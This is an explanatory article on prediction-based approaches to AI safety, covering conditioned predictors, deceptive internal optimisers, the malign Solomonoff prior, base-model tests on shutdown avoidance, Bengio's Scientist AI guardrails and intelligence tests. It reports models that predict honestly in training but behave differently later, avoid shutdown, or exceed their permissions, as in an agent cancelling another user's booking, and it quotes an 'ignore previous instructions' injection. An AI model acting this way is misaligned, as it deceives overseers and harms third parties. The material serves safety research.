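Operators could add conditions that make powerful AI less likely. One suggestion is to describe a nuclear war that halts chip production but leaves enough safety researchers alive to continue their work for decades. However, a hostile AI that already existed could have faked the reports of the war. If the model gives such an AI a probability of 1 in 1,000, a condition much less likely than that makes the AI more likely instead of ruling it out.

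Operators could also divide the work into many modest requests, but if each had an independent 0.5% chance of an AI author, as in the first row of the table, 200 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one AI author. Operators also could not safely build a long project by feeding each answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is evidence of an AI.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered accepting only machine-checked proofs. They expected this to fail because people can formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI, though this objection has since weakened for mathematics and software. They instead propose asking only for work that people could conceivably do, such as what a group of very capable researchers might achieve in five years under perfect conditions. Any ability the model has beyond that would go unused, but they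 hope the work would be enough to help make the next, more powerful systems safe.

If a model only predicts what people would write, then when it reasons in writing it would also have to divide a problem into the steps a person would use, even if other steps suited the model better. As with other oracles, its forecasts can also be self-fulfilling if they are published.

### Does human text limit a predictor to human ability?

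Operators might request only human-level work for safety, but Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) disputes the argument that a model trained on human text could never exceed that level. He points out that text can be much harder to predict than to write. Anyone can choose the primes 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8,633, 89, 97", but a model that has read only "8,633" must factor it to predict the rest.

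His example of a hash is more extreme. A hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone might post the hash of eight random letters, followed by the letters themselves. To predict the letters, a model would have to find the right string among 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. A model that can only guess loses 8 × log₂ 26 ≈ 37.6 bits on each string, while one that could reverse the hash would lose nothing. Training would therefore still reward improvement far beyond what any person can do.

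Less artificial text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what nature did, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. Yudkowsky also compares a predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes that person will make. She can play the part without being as prone to mistakes herself.

Several commenters accept that the reward continues past human level but object that this is weak evidence of what a particular network will learn. In the hash example, a guess with seven of the eight letters right produces an entirely different code, so the model gets no signal that it is close. Michaud's puzzle networks failed for a similar reason when they trained only on the combined task. Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. A finite model also gains much of its score from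 ordinary details such as synonyms and formatting, and may devote much of its capacity to them.

Experiments show that predictors can outperform the people they learn from, though by limited amounts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models were not given the board or the rules. A model trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500. One trained on players rated up to 1,300 reached about the same level, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

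The improvement came from sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most likely moves. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest divide equally among six mistakes. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. At τ = 0.5 it plays that move 73% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it plays it almost always. The model in effect takes a majority vote, which removes mistakes that players make independently but keeps those that most of them share.

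*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways a model can outperform its sources. The model can learn each subject from the people who know it best, and it can combine knowledge that no single person had. The framework does not cover discovering new skills, which would matter most for research beyond human level.

Evidence of discovery by pure predictors is weak. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new programs. The models solved a few problems when given 100 attempts at each, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, a model turned a message-encoding function into a decoding one by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. The models improved slowly with size but remained far behind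 similar models trained on the web, which contains a great deal of code.

These results suggest that a model trained on human text can do somewhat more than any single author of that text, and that the difficulty of the prediction task is a poor guide to how much more it can do. They do not establish an upper limit on the capability of larger predictors.

### The model and its characters

A base model can write the words of a doctor, a liar or a hostile AI. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed calling the model a simulator and the characters and events it produces simulacra. The simulator applies one learned rule to whatever text it receives, much as the laws of physics apply equally to people, who have goals, and to rocks, which do not. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, janus argued that such models fit none of the types that early safety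 researchers had debated, including agents and oracles. Given a question from a hospital, for example, a base model might continue with nine more questions, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it.

The distinction explains how a model without goals could produce goal-directed text. That text is risky because a predicted schemer's advice can be as harmful as a real schemer's. Yudkowsky objects to the term "simulator" because he thinks working out who is speaking may be harder than speaking as that person. A model might therefore need abilities that none of its characters has.

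### A goal-directed process inside the model

Training a model to predict text also does not guarantee that prediction is all that happens inside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people could be called predictors too, because their brains learn partly by predicting their next sensory input.

Hubinger and colleagues expect capable predictors to contain some kind of internal optimiser, a process that searches for options that serve a goal. People make plans, so a model that predicts them needs some ability to plan. It must also allocate its limited computation to the parts of a problem that most need it. Training might turn this optimiser towards a long-term goal of the model's own. The model could then predict accurately during training to avoid being changed, and give different answers once people relied on it.

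They reply that training for prediction is less likely to produce a deceptive model than training for most other objectives. Suppose that training favours simple solutions, and that describing what people want takes 500 bits while describing some arbitrary long-term goal takes only 50. A deceptive model could store the short goal and work out what its trainers wanted to see as it ran, which would make it much simpler than an honest one. If describing the prediction task takes only 40 bits, the deceptive model loses that advantage. Predicting the next word also doesn't directly reward a model for planning ahead, and gives it little reward for understanding its own situation.

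The reply has gaps. An honest predictor must also store a description of where its data come from, including how to treat unfamiliar cases, which could make it more complex than the deceptive model. Operators also cannot check predictions about papers that will never exist. Even an honest predictor might search for a program to help it, find a harmful one and run it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that keeping a predictor honest is the easiest problem of its kind they know of, but they still want tools for inspecting the model.

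### Strategic agents in an ideal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised a stranger objection in 2016. It concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts data by considering every computable explanation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula

ξ(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−K(i)) σᵢ(x).

Here ξ(x) is the weight given to the data x, σᵢ is the i-th hypothesis in a fixed list, and K(i) is the Kolmogorov complexity of i.

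Mark Xu develops Christiano's argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). In outline, it has four steps:

1. Some short programs compute whole universes, because simple laws can have complicated results.
2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use this prior to make important decisions.
3. The beings arrange for an easily described part of their universe to match the data those people have seen. A program that computes the universe and reads out that part is then a hypothesis that predicts the data well.
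4. At a crucial moment, the beings change the output to influence the decision.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where this would matter. People use the prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, so they can have the answer immediately. The beings could substitute an answer that served their own purposes.

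More data would not expose the malign hypothesis before its predictions diverge from the honest one's. As long as both predict the same data, the malign hypothesis has 2^(n−m) times the weight of the honest one, where n is the honest hypothesis's length in bits and m is the malign one's. A malign hypothesis ten bits longer than the honest one has about 0.1% of their combined weight, while one ten bits shorter has about 99.9%. It could be shorter because the honest hypothesis must specify where in our universe the data come from, while the beings can choose to imitate only data that feed into important decisions.

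A guarantee of accuracy would not prevent the attack either. For yes-or-no data, the expected squared errors of Solomonoff induction add up to at most about 0.35K, where K is the complexity of the true process in bits. If K is 1,000 bits, the limit is about 347. One disastrous forecast adds at most 1 to the total, so the guarantee does not rule it out.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth recalls an earlier reply that if ideal reasoning gives a high probability to our living in a simulation whose owners will interfere, then people should believe that too, and the forecast is not really an attack. Wyeth has since become less confident of this. Even if the forecast were reasonable, people might not want to follow advice that someone had designed to exploit them.

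The stronger reply is that nobody can run Solomonoff induction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that the prior is uncomputable, though computable approximations exist. A neural network of limited size could not simulate a universe for billions of years to predict the next word. The attack would work on a real system only if the system had enough compute to work out the beings' predictions. The argument, much like Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Shane, is therefore mainly a warning against predictors that search very widely through possible programs.

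A related risk, which Hubinger and colleagues take seriously, is that a model might give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation. Operators could not rule this out with a prompt, because a simulation could contain the same prompt. The researchers would prefer a model that represents its data as coming from particular physical sources, but they do not know how to ensure this through training.

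### Evidence from base models

Developers have trained all the leading models further with reinforcement learning, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how pure predictors behave. Hubinger and colleagues think it is plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human feedback is still a predictor, with a condition such as "the author is helpful" built into its predictions.

The mathematics gives this idea some support. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the base model gives to answer x, and r(x) the reward for that answer. Developers often subtract a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible result is then

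π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β),

which has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior. If the base model gives a helpful answer 10% of the time, and helpful answers earn 1 and others 0, then β = 0.5 raises the share to 45% and β = 0.1 to 99.96%. But the formula gives only the probabilities that ideal training would produce. A goal-directed system could match them during training and behave differently elsewhere.

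Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that the base models it studied could already produce the reasoning found in their trained versions. A base model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and reinforcement learning might make that solution routine. But if the chance were one in a trillion, in practice nobody would see the solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of tasks can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

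Base models can also contain more knowledge than their answers to direct questions reveal. *A Language Model from 1913* tested models on historical events from before their cut-off dates. The paper's own base model gave the right year and correct details for only 0.9% of the events. After training on questions whose answers came from pre-1913 text, it did so for 6.2%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of how base models behave. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI, told each model that it was an AI assistant, and gave it choices between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, and 9% when they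 instead added invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text.

Many of the added documents described situations similar to those in the test, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no documents. This fits the view that the model predicts what an AI character would do, based on what people have written about AI. The result does not show whether the model has goals of its own.

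The effect partly survived further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. However, a base model's behaviour is an unreliable guide to how the finished system will behave. A model given extra stories about badly behaved AI initially chose harmful actions 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, but it behaved better than the ordinary model after the same further training.

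## Scientist AI

A base model learns to predict human writing, so it learns to produce lies and flattery as readily as facts. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would try to explain what people write instead of continuing it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They suggested using it to speed up scientific research, check the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

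In 2026 Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the Predictor, the component that makes the forecasts, and gave a mathematical argument that training would rarely produce a dangerous one. Earlier work on oracles mostly concerned how to contain a finished superintelligence, whereas this design is meant to keep the system from developing goals as it learns.

### A claim and the fact behind it

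Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, illustrate the design with a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the product is a drug, and a hospital wants to know whether to believe the company. A Scientist AI would deal with the statement in three steps:

1. Before training, a program turns the statement into a record, such as "Company X stated on 3 March 2026 that its product is safe". The record is true whether or not the drug is dangerous.
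2. "The product is safe" becomes a separate hidden variable. It is either true or false, but the data do not contain its value.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability that the hidden variable is true, using the company's statement and all the other evidence.

Bengio and colleagues call the first step epistemic contextualisation. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements enter the data as facts. The program stores almost everything else as a named source's statement, with the date and place. For example, the data might include the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The Predictor would learn that the society said this, but would assign the claim a very low probability because it conflicts with most of the other evidence.

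A company's claim that its drug is safe may be weak evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of such drugs are safe, and that companies call their drug safe 99% of the time when it is and 90% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the company's claim raises the probability that the drug is safe from 70% to only 72%. If the hospital then measures an injury rate that is five times as likely with an unsafe drug as with a safe one, the probability falls to 34%.

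During training, the possible explanations for a source's claim must include that the claim is true. Otherwise the Predictor might learn only what companies tend to say. Bengio and colleagues expect hidden facts to be useful because one fact can explain many records. If the drug is unsafe, that could explain the injuries, a doctor's complaint and a later recall, while a model of what people say would need a separate explanation for each. Developers would need to test this assumption. One suggested test is to ask both whether the drug is safe and whether someone said so, then check that the answers stay consistent when the questions are reworded or translated.

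### Explanations and withheld answers

The Predictor can answer a question directly or with the help of an Explainer, a trained model that proposes hidden statements that might bear on the answer. The Predictor then estimates how likely each statement is and what would follow from it. For Company X, the Explainer might propose "the company tested the drug thoroughly". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 40%, and thinks the drug is 90% likely to be safe if it is true and 60% likely if it is false, the answer is

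0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72.

A real system would average over several sets of proposed statements, because it couldn't consider every possible set. It could show users these statements as its reasons. Training penalises inconsistency, so a direct answer of 90% would count as an error if the reasons supported only 72%.

The Predictor never contacts the outside world itself. A scaffold passes questions to it and decides which answers to release. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold applies a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate the chance of some harm, H, that the designers have specified. It compares the chance if the answer goes out with the chance if it does not:

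Δ = log-odds(H if released) − log-odds(H if withheld),

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and a negative Δ counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Suppose α is 0.5 and the chance of harm is 0.1% if the scaffold gives no answer. An answer that would raise the chance to 0.3% has a Δ of about 1.1, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that would raise the chance to 0.12% has a Δ of about 0.18, so the scaffold allows it. But ten such answers could together raise the chance to about 0.6% if their effects on the log-odds added up. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the total increase. They leave designers to work out how the effects of individual answers combine.

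The same guardrail could check an ordinary agent's actions. Lu and Bengio describe a user who asked an agent to move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the front of the queue. When the user objected, the agent could not restore it. A guardrail might have blocked the cancellation if its designers had counted losing a place in a gym class as a harm.

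### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no update or selection depends on the effects of a deployed answer. This rules out rewarding a Predictor because its answers pleased users, raised profits or even prevented harm, and it rules out choosing among versions by their results after deployment.

Suppose developers publish forecasts of Company X's sales from two versions of an AI. Version B proves more accurate, but only because investors believed its forecasts and made them come true. If the developers kept version B for its accuracy, they would be selecting for influence over the outcome. To avoid this, they must compare the versions on fixed data from before the forecasts were published. They may still use the new sales figures as ordinary observations in a later training run.

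The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including its own answers. The guardrail depends on these forecasts and acts on them through a rule in the scaffold that people can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let σ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let σQ be the Predictor Q with its questions relabelled in the same way. If ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) is the probability that a training step turns Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ, training is consequence-invariant when

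ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁)

for every such σ. Training then has no way to favour one future over another that was equally likely from the start.

Their example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance of a step right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A Predictor with a preference for position +10 could forecast 75% when the marker was left of that point and 25% when it was right of it. This would steer the marker to +10 while keeping every forecast accurate. A Predictor that treats left and right as mirror images cannot do this. If it pushes the marker right at +5, it must push equally hard to the left at −5, away from +10. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

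The formal requirement applies to the training process, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors whatever its developers do. Bengio and colleagues accept that outsiders could hardly tell from a system's behaviour whether the requirement had been met. The requirement also cannot stop customers from favouring influential predictors after training, which is the market effect Hudson described.

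### The safety bound

Training involves chance, since a network starts with random weights and sees its data in random order. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with releasing no answers.

The theorem groups possible Predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact posterior. It then states that, at every step of training,

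P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band. The following numbers are invented:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per million | Dangerous after training, per million | Share of training runs that end in this band |
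|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 10 | 10% |
| Medium | 5 | 50 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 20 | 60% |

R_shell is 5 per million, from the medium band. Training multiplies the dangerous fraction by 5, 10 and 20 in the three bands, so C_bad must be at least 20. If 20 is also enough for every other training step, the bound is 100 per million, or 0.01%. The bound is higher than the actual probability in this example, 28 per million, because it combines the worst figures from different bands.

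The proof is short. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad · R_shell, so the average over all the bands cannot be higher. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small. If training multiplied the dangerous fraction in the low band by 500,000, half the Predictors there would be dangerous. The bound would then be 2.5, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

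| Part of the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound follows if C_bad limits the effect of training | Proved |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band, so R_shell is small | Supported by informal arguments |
| Training does not concentrate on dangerous Predictors, so C_bad is small | Assumed, with consequence-invariant training as the main reason |
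| The exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior | Assumed |

A weaker result does not require C_bad to be small. If the last two assumptions hold, the system becomes safe as training approaches its limit, but it might be dangerous before then.

Developers would also struggle to measure R_shell. A network with random weights almost never answers well, so sampling such networks would reveal little about those with low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors at a given level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

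### Could the Predictor develop goals anyway?

As with language models, training might produce a Predictor containing an internal optimiser with its own goal. Dung and Mai (2025), who are not part of the project, raise a similar concern in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, suggesting that agency may emerge naturally, perhaps almost inevitably, in sufficiently capable systems.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated false answers. In their example, the Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users through 100 risky messages each, the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, only a fraction 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, would make them all.

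They also give a geometric version, which treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a d-dimensional space where m dimensions matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, on average m/d of the squared error lies in the harmful dimensions. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, that share is 1%. If a Predictor is dangerous once the share reaches 10%, their formula puts the fraction of dangerous Predictors below 10⁻³¹³.

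The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. The theorem does not require it, but these fractions would not be so tiny without it. A network that misunderstood one concept could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one network in 100 had that flaw, the dangerous fraction would be about 1%. A hidden goal could also coordinate errors, and Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of description lengths suggests that a network might store such a goal in very little space. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate fails if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

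Training might not catch the errors either. Suppose safety questions make up 10% of training, spread evenly over a trillion possible questions, and a harmful plan needs false answers to 10,000 of them. Those 10,000 questions would account for only a billionth of the training. The reply therefore depends on such Predictors being rare and on training not favoring them. Removing rewards for consequences eliminates one strong pressure toward them, though training could still favor them by accident.

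### Forecasts that change events

The design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, which can change the future but is not evidence about the past. If the scaffold publishes a low estimate of the drug's safety, Company X may go bankrupt, but the drug is no more dangerous than before.

When a forecast would influence its own outcome, the scaffold searches for a fixed point, meaning a forecast that would still be correct after it is published. If there are several, it chooses among them using human-written criteria, such as the least predicted harm. If there are none, it can publish the forecast closest to the outcome it would produce.

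This keeps the choice between forecasts out of the Predictor, but someone still has to make it. If forecasts of a 10% and a 60% chance of bankruptcy would each be accurate once published, a scaffold that publishes 10% to save Company X is steering events. The advantage is that people can read the scaffold's rule and object to it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking for forecasts about a world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Like a counterfactual oracle's answers, these forecasts wouldn't account for the effects of publishing them.

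### Knowledge the Predictor does not put into words

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its answers may not reflect its internal beliefs. Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem in 2021. In the case of Company X, the Predictor might come to treat "the product is safe" as meaning "regulators will conclude that the product is safe." Both meanings give the same answer whenever regulators are right. But if the company hid the drug's injuries well, the Predictor might detect the danger internally and still answer that the drug is safe.

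Bengio and colleagues reply that each hidden statement has to fit a lot of evidence at once, including measurements, paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. A distorted meaning would usually fit that evidence less well or take more information to describe. The Explainer also has to output its reasons in ordinary language, so people can inspect the reasons that affect the answer.

The reply is convincing where some evidence separates the two meanings, such as hospital records of injuries that regulators missed. Without such evidence, only the preference for simpler explanations can favour the right meaning. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved ELK, since a network may contain beliefs that no statement expresses. They argue that the safety bound doesn't require a full solution, because unspoken knowledge matters only if it produces coordinated false answers.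 This argument again depends on Predictors that give such answers being rare.

### Approximate answers

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over so many statements, and the data will always be limited. Bengio and colleagues therefore recommend safety margins. For example, if the Predictor's estimates are within three percentage points of the posterior, operators who want to approve only actions with less than a 5% chance of harm should approve only those with estimates below 2%.

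They are especially concerned about false confidence, such as an estimate above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that such errors become rare with enough training, assuming that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. Even then, the Predictor could give confident wrong answers to a few questions. Operators also need to know the size of the error to set a margin, and the theory does not yet provide a way to measure it.

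The argument for safety is that approximation does not give the Predictor an incentive to steer events. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but even without such goals, an error in the guardrail could let a dangerous action through.

### Agents built around the Predictor

Another objection is that a competitive system must act, because it needs to run experiments, search for information and use tools. Bengio and colleagues would leave these actions to the scaffold or to people. For instance, the scaffold could search the web to improve an answer, but any document it found would first go through contextualisation. If a web page contained the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor would receive a record that the page contained them, which might keep it from treating them as a command.

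A scaffold could even get plans from an ordinary, untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check them. In Lu and Bengio's example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Lu and Bengio also propose other protections, including human approval for important actions and a monitor that receives copies of the agent's activity through a one-way channel.

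These systems may be useful, but the safety theorem does not cover them, because it concerns goals that arise inside the Predictor and their goals come from the scaffold or the agent. Anyone who controlled the scaffold could also remove the guardrail. Without any further training, the Predictor would then give forecasts that the guardrail had blocked, such as which of several attacks would do the most damage.

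Dung and Mai still see value in Scientist AI as one protection among several. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all of them fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. They tentatively judge that Scientist AI avoids several weaknesses that common training methods share, such as the risk that a system pretends to have good goals during training, which arguably requires agency.

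### Risks outside the argument

Bengio and colleagues set aside several ways in which even an honest Predictor could contribute to harm:

- People could misuse accurate forecasts, and the theorem does not cover deliberate misuse.
- The Predictor could make honest mistakes because it lacks data or computing power.
- The prior or the data could be unsuitable. If the prior treated drug companies as almost incapable of lying, Company X's statement would count for far too much. Someone might also choose the prior or the data deliberately to produce harmful forecasts.
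- Several Predictors could influence one another. The theorem covers a single Predictor, so it does not show that two would be safe if each responded to the other's forecasts.

The design also lacks a completed contextualisation algorithm. Bengio and colleagues say what the algorithm must do but not how to build it. An error in contextualisation could be serious. If the algorithm stored "the product is safe" as a fact, the Predictor would treat the company's claim as settled.

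The guardrail also requires people to define the harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question of values. And it works only if withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which sometimes it isn't. If a doctor asks for the antidote to a poison, refusing to answer could kill the patient.

### Capability compared with ordinary models

Bengio and colleagues argue that their design can keep all of a language model's predictive ability. For example, to recover the probability that the next word is "safe", one could ask the Predictor how likely the text is to continue in a way that begins with "safe". This suggests that contextualised data can preserve what an ordinary model learns. It does not show that a Predictor would learn as efficiently as an ordinary model, and they report no experiments testing the claim.

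Developers would also have to train the Predictor from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may already have picked up their goals. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments that retrain an existing language model with the new objective could still provide evidence about safety and accuracy.

Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They have not measured this gap, but a new method would have to catch up with years of work on the existing one. They think private companies are unlikely to accept the loss of capability because they fear falling behind, and that publicly funded projects may be better placed to try the method.

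### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped found modern deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. LawZero said it was responding to evidence of deception and self-preservation in leading AI models (LawZero, 2025). It began with US$30 million, which Bengio expected to pay for about 18 months of basic research (Axios, *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025). By August it had raised more than US$35 million and secured a grant from the Gates Foundation to develop benchmarks and algorithms (Hemmadi, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, 2025).

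In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, which greatly increased its budget. Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a partnership for computing power in Canada.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because his research pointed to a technical solution. The published results are still mainly theoretical. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check*. The first use will be a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' models, such as Claude and Gemini.

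## Measuring a general agent by ordering it to predict

Developers would train a Scientist AI only to predict. Other researchers have proposed giving a prediction task to an agent that can do much more, to measure its intelligence. General intelligence is hard even to define, so an easily scored task like prediction is an attractive test.

### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. They include every environment that a program could simulate, as long as its rewards never add up to more than 1. An agent π then has the score

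Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ, V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight.

These weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. An agent that expects 10 does better on average, because the environment that continues with 10 is simpler and so has more weight.

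An agent can be superb at one task and still score badly. Legg and Hutter's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It would earn a high reward at chess, but chess takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. The longer *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. The following invented numbers compare Deep Blue with a simple program that learns a little from any kind of reward:

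| Environment | Length in bits | Weight | Deep Blue's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very simple game | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Slightly harder game | 4 | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 20 | about 1/1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.031 | 0.175 |

The ranking depends on the programming language that defines the lengths. If a language described chess in one bit and each of the other two games in one bit more than before, Deep Blue would score 0.52 and the simple learner 0.09. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the language can reorder agents, but they expect this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity.

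Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) proposes an approximation for practical tests.

### The commanded predictor

In 2011 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested a narrower test, which scores a program by how difficult an adversary it can learn to predict. Alexander and Hibbard (2021), in *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, describe how to apply this test to a general agent:

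1. Testers order the agent to act as a predictor in a game of guessing binary digits.
2. They immediately block all of the agent's inputs except the digits that its adversary plays.

The resulting system is a predictor in the formal sense, which takes a list of past digits and returns a 0 or a 1. Its score serves as a proxy for the intelligence of the underlying agent. The method requires an agent that understands ordinary language and obeys even open-ended orders, such as an order to write an endless poem about trees until further notice.

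Alexander and Hibbard call the result an approximation. They note that testers could just as well order the agent to play chess and use its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. They favour the guessing game partly because intelligence seems closely connected with prediction and partly because the game has no highest level of skill.

Unlike a system that developers trained only for accuracy, a commanded predictor still has a general agent behind it.

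### Playing against an evader

The predictor plays against an adversary called an evader. In each round, they each choose a digit at the same time and then see each other's choice. The predictor wins the round if the digits match, and the evader wins if they differ. Both are deterministic programs, so each choice depends only on the opponent's earlier choices. The predictor learns the evader if it wins every round from some point onwards, no matter how many rounds it loses before then.

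A "copycat" predictor guesses 1 in the first round and then repeats the evader's previous digit. One evader always plays 0. Another simulates the copycat and plays the opposite of its next guess.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copycat's guess against the constant evader | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant evader's digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copycat's guess against the simulating evader | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
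| Simulating evader's digit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The copycat loses one round to the constant evader and then always wins, but it loses every round to the simulating evader. Any predictor has a simulating evader that defeats it in every round, so no predictor can learn every evader. Another predictor could learn the evader that defeats the copycat, because that evader's digits alternate.

Alexander and Hibbard also write that for any predictor p, one can easily build a predictor p⁺ that learns everything p learns and at least one more evader. This is true if evaders ignore the guesses and play fixed sequences. Let z be the sequence that always contradicts p. The predictor p⁺ can guess the digits of z until the evader plays a different digit, then switch to p's guesses. It learns z, and it still learns every fixed sequence that p learns, because each of those sequences differs from z at some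 point.

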